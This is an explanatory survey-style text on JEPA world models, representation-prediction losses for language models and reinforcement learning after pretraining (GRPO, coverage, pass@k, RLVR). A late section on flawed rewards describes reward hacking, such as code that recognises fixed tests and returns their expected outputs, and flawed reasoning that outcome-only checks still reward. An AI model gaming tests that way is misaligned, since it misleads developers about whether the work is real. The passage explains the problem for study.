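A JEPA predicts a representation of the hidden part of its input, and no part of the model produces pixels. If the prediction is (0.5, 1.0) and the target is (0.7, 0.8), the loss is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers. In video, the hidden part can be a later frame. In robotics, the predictor also receives the robot's action.

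### The constant-representation problem

Suppose the encoders output (0, 0) for every image. The predictor can then output (0, 0) every time and get a loss of zero, the best possible score, even though the representation contains no information. Researchers call this collapse. It can't happen in the same way with next-token prediction, because the text fixes the right answer and the model can't change it.

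One remedy is to make the target encoder a slow-moving copy of the encoder. Gradient descent changes only the encoder and the predictor. After each step, the procedure sets every parameter of the target encoder to, for example, 99.6% of its old value plus 0.4% of the encoder's value. Updates to the encoder therefore can't immediately make the target easier to predict. This makes collapse less likely in practice, but a constant representation would still give a loss of zero.

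LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced in November 2025, penalizes collapse directly. It pushes the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, in which each number follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of the others. Checking this in hundreds of dimensions at once would be hard, so the method projects the representations onto random lines and checks each line separately:

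penalty = (1/M) × the sum over M random directions u of T(representations projected onto u)

T is a standard statistic that measures how far a set of values is from a bell curve. A constant representation projects to a single point on every line, so its penalty is high. This method is called SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization). The rest of LeJEPA's loss is the squared distance between the representations of two related views, such as consecutive video frames. LeJEPA doesn't need a predictor or a target encoder.

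Fu and colleagues tested the effect of removing the penalty from LeWorldModel, a JEPA that adds a predictor and robot actions to LeJEPA's recipe. In their simulated task, Push-T, a robot has to push a T-shaped block into position. A linear probe predicted the block's state from the representation with an R² of 0.95 when the model was trained with SIGReg and zero when it was trained without it.

### Planning with V-JEPA 2

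V-JEPA 2, a video model that Meta released in 2025, shows what a learned representation can be used for. Its developers pretrained an encoder on video, froze it, and trained a predictor to work out how a robot's actions would change the representation. A robot can then plan towards a picture of the goal:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into representations.
2. The planner draws many random sequences of actions, and the predictor estimates the representation that each would lead to.
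3. The planner keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats.
4. The robot carries out the first few actions of the best plan, takes a new image and starts again.

The planner only has to compare representations, so predicting pixels would be unnecessary. According to Fu and colleagues, V-JEPA 2 planned for physical robots, while several other JEPA models had controlled robots only in simulation. But the method depends on whether distances between representations reflect real differences in the scene.

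### When LeJEPA recovers the hidden variables

In May 2026, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that under certain conditions LeJEPA must recover the hidden variables behind its data. For a robot arm with two joints, these would be the two joint angles. The image can depend on them in a very complicated way, but the theorem makes strong assumptions about the variables themselves:

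- They are independent of each other, and each follows a bell curve.
- Each one changes between views by the rule z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise, where ρ is the correlation between the two views and the noise also follows a bell curve.
- The representation has exactly as many numbers as there are hidden variables, and its distribution matches SIGReg's target.

The loss is then as low as possible only if the representation is a rotation (or mirror image) of the true variables. The proof splits each number in the representation into a part that is linear in the hidden variables, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The linear part has a correlation of ρ between views, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. The loss for each number is 2 − (2 × correlation), so any nonlinear part raises it. In this example, the loss is 0.2 for a purely linear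 number and 0.29 for one that is half linear and half quadratic.

Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse. Among worlds with independent variables, unchanging statistics and added noise, only the bell curve gives this guarantee.

A rotation can mix the variables. For the arm, one learned number might represent the sum of the two angles and the other their difference. This doesn't matter to a planner that only measures distance to the goal, since rotation leaves distances unchanged, but it matters to anyone who wants to read or change one variable at a time. According to *DSReg* (2026), no criterion that depends only on the distribution of the representations can remove this ambiguity.

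Klindt and colleagues tested the theorem on images of a simulated two-joint arm. When the angles followed the assumptions, the representation matched them with an R² of up to 0.95. When the images came from an arm controlled by a program trained to reach goals, the R² for predicting the representation from the true angles never exceeded 0.5. A linear readout from the representation still recovered the two angles with R² values of 0.80 and 0.78 in the best case, so the representation kept much of the information about them. The goal-directed data broke several of the assumptions at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

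This is a practical problem because robots usually learn from purposeful demonstrations rather than random movement. The theorem also covers only the encoder, while a planner needs to know the effects of actions. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) extends the theory to actions and points out that accurate prediction does not in general recover the causes of what happens. The transformers that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law had the same problem, so predicting representations instead of tokens doesn't remove it.

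### Changing the colours

LeCun's argument suggests that a good representation should drop irrelevant details such as the colour of the background. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, tested this on Push-T with three models that plan in representation space. LeWorldModel and PLDM learned their encoders from the task, while DINO-WM used a frozen encoder that had already trained on a large collection of images. These are the success rates after changing one thing in the scene:

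| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of the background | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |
| Shape of the block | 12.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

LeWorldModel scored 94% and DINO-WM 92% in a separate test under familiar conditions. The much lower starting scores here are probably due to a harder set-up, which uses random starts and goals instead of ones taken from expert recordings.

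The training data didn't include the new colours, so the two task-trained encoders were never trained to ignore colour. DINO-WM's performance fell much less when the pusher changed colour, which suggests that varied training images help, although its performance was lower to begin with. None of the three models predicts pixels, so the test can't show whether a pixel-predicting model would have been more or less brittle.

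Maes and colleagues also found that LeWorldModel's prediction errors were about as large on plans that worked as on plans that failed. A low loss on representations is therefore weak evidence that a model is good for planning, even when the representation hasn't collapsed.

### LeWAM

Fu and colleagues' model, LeWAM, appeared in October 2026. It has only about 17 million parameters, and it learns to choose actions at the same time as it learns to predict their results:

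loss = error in the next representation + error in the demonstrated actions + λ × SIGReg penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. To plan, LeWAM proposes actions similar to the demonstrations, predicts where they lead, and adjusts them by gradient descent to end closer to the goal. Across ten simulated tasks it succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. On four tasks with more distant goals, the figures were 46.2% and 10.9%. LeWAM also planned about 32 times as fast, because it didn't have to start from random actions.

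Much of this improvement seems to come from imitating the demonstrations. On four of the tasks, LeWAM succeeded 86.7% of the time without planning. Planning did raise its success rate on Push-T by 14.7 percentage points.

The demonstrated actions also help prevent collapse, since they are fixed targets that the encoder can't change. Without SIGReg, a probe could still read the block's state from LeWAM's representation with an R² of 0.88, while the R² for LeWorldModel's representation dropped to zero.

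The results on a physical robot were less impressive. LeWAM succeeded in 30 of 90 trials, and a version with a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder succeeded in 32. Diffusion Policy, an ordinary imitation method, succeeded in 35, and π0.5, a much larger model that takes language instructions, succeeded in 26. These differences mean little with so few trials. LeWAM also acted without planning, so the trials don't show whether predicting representations helps a real robot plan.

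NVIDIA researchers gave the same name to a different model. Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) report in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* that its representation was far less affected by visual distractors than that of a model trained to reconstruct its observations. This supports LeCun's argument more directly than a comparison between two JEPAs does. However, their model controlled the robot only as well as an ordinary policy of the same size with the same encoder.

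### Does the argument apply to text?

Text is already abstract. The sentence "the car passed the tree", for example, doesn't describe the leaves. A language model can also give a separate probability to every token in its vocabulary, while no model can list a probability for every possible image. A next-token model still has to predict some details that hardly matter, such as whether a writer will choose "big" or "large", but far fewer than a model that predicts video.

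Predicting a single representation also creates a problem when several continuations are possible. Suppose a text reads "The jury found him" and the next word is equally likely to be "guilty" or "innocent". If the encoder represents these words as 1 and −1, the best prediction under squared error is their average, 0, which corresponds to neither. The loss is 1 whichever word comes next. The encoder could reduce the loss to zero by giving both words the same representation, but that would erase the difference between them. A next-token model gives each word a probability of 50% and keeps them distinct.

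Dinh and Vo argue that this is why JEPA works better on images, where the surroundings usually leave little doubt about a hidden patch. They trained a text JEPA and a BERT model on 3 million English sentences, froze both, and tested them on other tasks. BERT scored 81.9% on classifying film reviews and 59.7% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The JEPA scored 50.0% and 33.3%, the same as guessing. In a related experiment, the text model stopped improving at predicting the hidden representations before its representations collapsed, which fits the explanation that ambiguity causes the collapse.

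The experiment was small, and Dinh and Vo didn't search for the best settings for text. Their model used a slow-moving target encoder without SIGReg. They argue that SIGReg wouldn't be enough, because it controls the overall spread of the representations, not whether the context determines them. But the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes data2vec, a 2022 model that predicts representations of masked input without predicting tokens, as competitive on language as well as on images and speech.

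### Adding a representation loss to next-token prediction

Most of the recent work on language keeps the token loss and adds a second loss. In *LLM-JEPA*, Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025) treat a description and code with the same meaning as two views of one thing. The description might be "lines that contain a digit", and the code might be a search pattern that finds those lines. The model learns to predict the representation of one from the other, as well as to predict tokens.

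According to the survey, this beat ordinary fine-tuning on several benchmarks and with more than one model family. Its main limitation is that it needs pairs of texts with the same meaning, and most text doesn't come with a second version. *DLLM-JEPA* avoids this in diffusion language models by using the noise process to make two views of a single text, and reports a gain of 1.8 percentage points on GSM8K. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) keeps the pairs but also stores earlier ones for the model to train on again, which gave better results than LLM-JEPA on four datasets.

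Next implicit token prediction works on ordinary text, so developers can use it throughout pretraining. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NITP*, start from the observation that the next-token loss grades only the final probabilities. Many different internal states can give the same probabilities, and as training goes on the states tend to crowd into a narrow range of directions. The added loss gives the model a target for the internal state as well:

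total loss = next-token loss + λ × (1 − cosine similarity between the predicted and actual representation of the next token)

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match. The prediction comes from the model's last layer, and the target comes from one of its early layers after that layer has processed the next token in context. The target for "bank" can therefore differ between a text about rivers and one about money. Giving every token the same representation would not be a good solution, because training doesn't adjust the target to make it easier to predict, and the next-token loss still requires the model to tell tokens apart.

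Zhang and colleagues tested this method on models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. On the largest, it raised the MMLU-Pro score by 5.7 percentage points and the CommonsenseQA score by 4.3. It added about 2% to the computation for training and none to the computation for running the model.

These gains are large for a change that adds little compute, but they aren't evidence for LeCun's argument about wasted capacity. The model still has to predict every token, and the added target is a representation of that same token, not a summary that drops its details. On the largest model, the added loss fell to 0.04, an average similarity of 0.96, although no model can be that sure of the next token. The early-layer representations of the likely tokens probably point in similar directions already, so the method may work mainly by keeping the internal states well spread out, as Zhang and colleagues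 suggest.

### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun now believes that large language models can't lead to real-world intelligence because they learn no model of how physical events cause one another, according to Tech Times (2026). He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds world models based on JEPA. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and plans to start with healthcare, robotics and industrial automation. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, expected it to take about a year to produce something usable in real products.

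The claim that language models learn no model of the world is too strong. Othello-GPT used an internal representation of the board learned from lists of moves, though later tests found such representations to be partial. LeCun also doesn't separate the effects of the training objective from those of the data. A model trained only on text has never processed a video of a falling object, so its mistakes about physics may come from its training data rather than from token prediction. To tell which is responsible, researchers would have to train a token predictor and a JEPA on the same video, with similar computation, and compare them on the same physical tasks.

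Scale is the larger gap in the evidence. LeWAM is more than 20,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and the language results at billions of parameters come from models that still predict tokens. Even CrossBERT, a text encoder that LeCun worked on, learns by restoring hidden tokens. No published language model of comparable size has learned only by predicting representations and can answer questions or write code as well as a next-token model. Such a model would also need a way to turn its representations into words. Companies have spent far more on next-token prediction than on any alternative, so the absence of a rival doesn't prove that one is impossible. But without a rival, the claim that next-token prediction is a dead end lacks the comparison that could support it.

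## Learning from reward after pretraining

The objectives so far all grade a model against something derived from its training data, such as the next token, a hidden word or a representation. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model on scores for its own responses, and it played a large part in producing reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

Researchers disagree about whether training on reward gives models new ways of solving problems or mostly makes them more likely to use solutions they could already produce after pretraining.

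### The reward objective

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model responds to a prompt x with the text y, and let q(y | x) be the same probability before reinforcement learning began. In the simplest case, the reward R is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Training tries to maximize an average, which Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, write in slightly different notation:

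objective = average over prompts x and the model's responses y of [R(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / q(y | x))]

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. The penalty helps keep the text readable and limits how far the model can exploit mistakes in the reward. Suppose a correct response had a probability of 0.1 under the starting model and now has 0.4. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, so the response contributes 0.86 instead of 1.

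For any one prompt, the best possible model under this objective is the starting model with the probability of every correct response multiplied by e^(1/β) and the total rescaled to 1. If β is 0.5 and the starting model is right 10% of the time, the odds of a correct response rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9, or a probability of 45%. The probabilities of all correct responses grow by the same factor, so none of these responses disappears. But many recent training recipes leave out the penalty, and then nothing in the objective prevents some correct responses from disappearing.

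### One training step

Most of the experiments on this question use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a simplified version. The procedure samples a group of G responses to one prompt, scores them, and compares each with the rest of the group:

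advantage of response i = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

It then moves the parameters in the direction

(1/G) × the sum over responses i of advantageᵢ × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the change in parameters that raises the log probability of response i fastest. Suppose a group has four responses and one is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The step makes the first more likely and the others less likely.

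By the chain rule, the log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so raising it is the same calculation as ordinary next-token training on that response. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as guessing and checking, followed by next-token training that weights each guess by its reward. Every token in a response gets the same weight, so training on a response with a correct final answer also reinforces any mistakes made on the way to it.

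If all four responses are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Rare correct answers

Log loss and reward differ most in how they treat a correct answer that the model rarely gives. Suppose a problem has two correct methods, A and B, and each appears in half of the solutions in the training data:

| Probability of A | Probability of B | Average log loss | Average reward |
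|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 99% | 1% | 3.33 bits | 1 |
| 100% | 0% | infinite | 1 |

Prediction penalizes a model heavily for dropping any answer that occurs in the data. Reward is at its maximum as long as the model always gives some correct answer. (The same indifference can damage calibration.)

In practice, training without the penalty tends to drift towards the last row. Take a simplified model with one softmax score for each method. On average, a training step changes a method's score in proportion to

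probability of the method × (its reward − the average reward)

If the model uses A with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.02 and a wrong method otherwise, the average reward is 0.32. A's score changes by 0.3 × 0.68 = 0.204 and B's by 0.02 × 0.68 ≈ 0.014. A's score rises 15 times as fast, although both methods are correct, because the model uses A 15 times as often.

### Human preferences and automatic checks

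In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The reward model scores each response, and the difference between the two scores determines the predicted preference. If the scores are 2 and 1, for example, the first response should win 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, of comparisons. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) notes that this method suits open-ended requests, and that direct preference optimization and its variants don't use an explicit reward model.

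In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the automatic check might compare a final answer with the known one or run code on a set of tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also lists valid proofs and simulator scores as possible rewards, and gives the availability of such checks as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models.

A reward model can score a poem or an apology, but it only predicts human opinion, and a language model can learn to exploit its errors. An automatic check is harder to exploit and takes little compute, but it works only on tasks for which someone has devised a check. Some developers now have another model verify answers in subjects without a simple test, which makes the distinction between the two methods less clear.

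### Why reward needs a pretrained model

A network with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Almost every group of responses would be entirely wrong, so GRPO would have nothing to reinforce. Developers therefore mostly wait until after pretraining to train with reward.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, analyse what pretraining has to provide. Their central quantity is coverage, which concerns how much probability the model places on good responses. For N attempts at a prompt, they define the coverage profile as

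Cov_N = the probability, for a response y drawn from the data, that P(y | x) in the data ÷ P(y | x) in the model ≥ N

Cov_N is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so lower is better. Suppose the model makes 10% of responses 1,000 times too rare and gets the rest about right. Cov₁₀₀ is then 0.1, and a hundred attempts would probably not make up for how rarely the model produces that 10%. Cov₁₀₀₀₀ is zero.

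Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, a method that samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They suggest more cautiously that some form of coverage is probably also necessary for GRPO and similar methods, for which the theory is less complete.

Next-token prediction produces coverage because of the logarithm in its loss. Making a response 1,000 times too rare adds about 10 bits to its loss, so training strongly favors leaving some probability on everything in the data. But the average loss is a poor measure of coverage. Suppose a model's loss is 0.01 nats per token above the minimum. Over a response of 2,000 tokens, this adds up to 20 nats. If the excess were spread evenly over all responses, a typical response would be about 500 million times too rare. In experiments on a graph task, the total excess loss grew with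 the length of the response, but coverage did not get worse. During one training run, the loss kept falling while coverage got worse. The base model with the lowest loss is therefore not always the best one to train with reward.

The theory assumes that the pretraining data contain good responses to the task. If they don't, low loss on those data doesn't guarantee that the model covers the task.

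### How reward amplifies a rare solution

Tsilivis and colleagues studied a task that a model had not fully learned from next-token training but then learned quickly from reward. The model receives a row of numbers, each 1 or −1, and has to give their product. Some training examples contain only the answer, while others show the running product. For the row 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, a short example gives "−1" and a long one gives "1, −1, 1, 1, −1".

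Long examples are easy to learn from, since each step is one multiplication. Learning to multiply 50 such numbers in a single step is extremely hard, so on short responses the model can only guess. If a quarter of the examples are long, the pretrained model writes a correct long response a quarter of the time and guesses otherwise, so it's right 62.5% of the time (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5). But if it always picks the most probable token, it always gives a short response and is right only half the time.

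This changes when the share of long examples, p, passes one third. A long response always begins with the first number in the row, while a short one begins with it half the time by chance. Once the model has written that number, continuing is more probable than stopping only if p > (1 − p)/2, or p > 1/3. The transformers in the experiments had the same threshold.

If training instead keeps only the correct responses and repeats next-token training on them, it keeps all the long responses but only half of the short ones. The odds of a long response therefore double each round, from 1:3 to 2:3 to 4:3. The share of long responses rises from 25% to 40% to 57%, passing the threshold in the first round.

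In an experiment with rows of 50 numbers, a model trained on next-token prediction still did no better than guessing after about 10 million examples when it picked its most probable tokens. After a switch to reinforcement learning, accuracy rose to 100% within a small number of further examples, and the typical response grew from 1 number to 50. This could explain why reasoning models write more as training goes on. The switch did not always work if it came too early in pretraining, before the model had learned enough from the long examples.

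The training data included examples of the long method from the start, so the model did not discover it through reward. When 75% of the examples were long, the model learned the task through next-token prediction alone. In this task, reward made up for a data mixture with too few long examples.

### Does reward teach new abilities?

Researchers usually approach this question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

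pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice p is unknown, so researchers sample more than k answers and calculate how often a random k of them would include a correct one.

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves them with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.02, and after reinforcement learning the probabilities are 0.95 and 0. Averaged over both problems, the results are:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
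|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

The trained model is about three times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt, which is what matters to someone who asks a question once. But it can no longer solve the second problem, and the base model does better when both get eight or more attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, across several families of models. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training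 problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Further checks suggested that the trained models were using solutions the base models could already produce. With enough attempts, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability. Raising the temperature to make the trained model's answers as varied as the base model's didn't close the gap. A weak penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help either, since it left pass@1 about the same and greatly lowered pass@128.

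Distillation, unlike training on reward, extended what the model could do. A model trained by next-token prediction on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its own base model at every k. But distillation needed a teacher that already had the ability.

Wu and colleagues compared models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model with unusually long reinforcement learning, solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed 175 that its starting model solved. The difference is smaller in proportion, because the starting model solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions. The trained model solved 5.7% of the questions that the starting model failed, and failed 6.8% of those the starting model solved. For most questions, the benefit of training was greater reliability. On one graph-colouring task, accuracy on a single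 attempt rose from 12% to 96%, although both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

### Lucky answers

Pass@k usually counts only the final answer, so a model can score by luck. For example, every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. On AIME 2024 and 2025, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva, and its effect was less clear on two easier tests because the base model also soon found correct solutions.

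The new measure depends on who or what checks the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter language model judge each solution several times, and checked some of its verdicts by hand. Its verdicts may still be biased toward the tidy style of a trained reasoning model over the messier text of a base model. Yue and colleagues had also read some of the base model's rare successes, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 hard school-level problems and for five of six clear cases from AIME 2024. Those samples are too small to rule out frequent guessing on other problems. Together, the two studies suggest that pass@k overstates what base models can do on hard competition problems, but nobody has measured well by how much.

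### Experiments that control both stages

Nobody can be sure what a commercial or open model's pretraining data contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training small models, with 100 million parameters, entirely on artificial word problems. Pretraining covered problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning then used problems from one of four ranges of difficulty, and an attempt counted as correct only if every step was right.

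On problems of the kind covered in pretraining, reward improved pass@1 but never pass@128. Rewarding the model on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could only occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations. Reward worked best on problems just beyond the model's reliable range, because easier ones left nothing to gain and much harder ones produced almost no successes to reinforce.

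They also varied how much pretraining text came from a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When the share was 0.1% or less, training on reward did not transfer the model's skills to that setting. When the share was 1%, made up only of the simplest problems, the model learned to solve problems there with 20 operations. This fits the idea of coverage well, since training on reward needs only a little relevant pretraining to extend a model's skills to much harder problems.

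These results explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics and code, which pretraining data cover heavily. The controlled experiment also showed no gain at large k on tasks that were heavily covered in pretraining.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) examines what the new solutions consist of. The researchers pretrained a transformer on single steps in a string-rewriting game, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, writing out every step took too many tokens, so the model learned to combine steps, replacing "bae" with "a" in one move, and then reused such moves. On the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved none of the problems in 1,024 attempts, while the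 rewarded model could reliably solve such problems within 16. Training Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits had a similar effect.

The combined moves weren't in the pretraining data, so this is good evidence that training on reward can produce new procedures from familiar parts. But the length limit made the problems hard, and with a higher limit the pretrained model might have solved some of them one step at a time.

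### Reward compared with imitating successes

Abdulsalam and colleagues also provide the fairest comparison between reward and imitation, in which both methods use the same prompts and the same check for success. The imitation method, rejection fine-tuning, trains a model by ordinary next-token prediction on only its successful attempts at problems. It improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, kept improving and ended far ahead on the hardest problems.

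In the experiment, rejection fine-tuning produced many more invalid shortcuts than GRPO, even though both methods tried many new moves. The difference seems to come from GRPO also learning from failures. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, of which four succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and all four failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy the two successes that contain the shortcut. GRPO gives each success an advantage of 1 and each failure −1, so it reinforces the shortcut twice and discourages it four times.

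Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning on good worked solutions from an outside source. They then measured how many problems the model could solve in 256 attempts on six tests. Fine-tuning maintained or increased this number on all six, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning did better with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), and fine-tuning did better with 256 (66.9% against 55.2%). The comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective, because the fine-tuned model learned from complete solutions, which contain much more information than a verdict of right or wrong.

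The two methods can also work together. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails. To make use of such problems, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained models in three rounds. In each round, they identified which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts, gave it a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then applied GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed to solve a problem, 226 became solvable, though about 38 cases that had been solvable no longer were.

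This shows that a training process that includes reward can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but not that reward alone can do so. The study compared the full method with ordinary RLVR, so it can't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from the effect of the choice of problems. The results also varied by model. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR had the higher pass@256 on two of the three tests.

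### A few decisive tokens

If reward mostly redirects abilities learned in pretraining, it might need to change only a few of a model's token choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on 120 AIME problems with Qwen3-4B and a version of it trained with GRPO. The training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write each solution but substituted the trained model's top choice wherever the two models preferred different tokens, which happened at about 4% of positions. This raised the base model's pass@1 to 18.4%, an increase about nine tenths as large as the one from GRPO training.

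A surprisingly large part of the improvement came from the first word. The trained model always began with "Alright", and making the base model start that way raised its score to 13.2% without any other substitutions. But the later substitutions added more than the first did, and fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce their effect.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward only exaggerates the base model's existing preferences. They sampled from the base model in a way that strongly favoured its more probable responses. This helped slightly on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME. The trained model had therefore learned something that this sampling could not provide, even though the base model could carry out nearly all of the trained model's solutions itself.

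Mixing the two models also avoided some of the usual loss of variety. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%. The combination has to run both models at every token, so it is more useful as an experiment than as a product.

On present evidence, ordinary RLVR on familiar kinds of problem mainly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, and the model often loses a few rare solutions. RLVR can produce new combinations of skills when the problems are slightly too hard for the model and it already has the component skills. Wen and colleagues note that most published studies use models with at most 32 billion parameters. AI companies train much larger models with far more reinforcement learning, and the balance between reinforcing existing solutions and producing new ones could be different there.

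### Generalization and forgetting

Two studies from 2025 compared how models trained with reward and models trained with supervised fine-tuning perform outside the training task. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained models on a navigation task and on a card game that involved combining four cards to make 24. They then changed the rules, for example by making a jack count as 11 instead of 10. Models trained with reward carried over much of what they had learned, while fine-tuned models tended to keep following the old rules. The title slightly overstates the contrast, since the models needed some fine-tuning before reward training to produce answers in a format that could be scored.

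Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning damaged a model's older abilities less than supervised fine-tuning did when both brought it to the same level on a new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's responses on the new task had moved from those of the starting model. Reinforcement learning trains on responses the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on solutions the developer supplies, which may be far from the model's own responses.

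In a small experiment, a model fine-tuned on correct answers chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting model forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Next-token prediction therefore doesn't in itself cause more forgetting, and the source of the training text matters more. This is consistent with the results on coverage, since a method that stays close to the starting model preserves more of it but has difficulty finding solutions far from it.

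### What a flawed reward teaches

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. For example, a model rewarded for passing a fixed set of tests might write code that recognizes those tests and returns the expected outputs. The training step does not distinguish this code from a real solution, and reinforces it whenever it scores better than the model's other attempts.

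Reasoning is vulnerable to a less obvious version of the problem, because most RLVR checks only the final answer. Suppose half of a model's responses use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and half use flawed reasoning, which does so 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.6, so sound reasoning has a positive advantage on average and flawed reasoning a negative one. Wen and colleagues prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning under similar assumptions. But responses that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning still get a positive advantage, and training would favour any shortcut that led to the right answer more often than sound reasoning did.

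When Wen and colleagues repeated a published training run, the model's answers to the easier training questions were almost all correct after 180 steps, but a substantial share of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding correct answers is also not enough to ensure either that a reader can work out the answer from the written reasoning or that the reasoning affects the answer. This matters to anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its reasoning.

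One remedy is to reward the steps as well as the answer. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that this reduced reward hacking and improved accuracy on their artificial word problems. A program could check every step because the researchers had generated each problem from a known chain of calculations. Most real tasks have no such record, so another model has to judge the steps, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes too.

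## Using reward during pretraining

Reinforcement learning on reasoning usually needs problems with checkable answers, which people have to write or collect. Ordinary text is far more plentiful, and the token that follows each position serves as a known answer. Several groups have therefore tried to train models with reward on the kind of text used for pretraining. The model writes out its reasoning before predicting what comes next, and training reinforces the reasoning that leads to good predictions.

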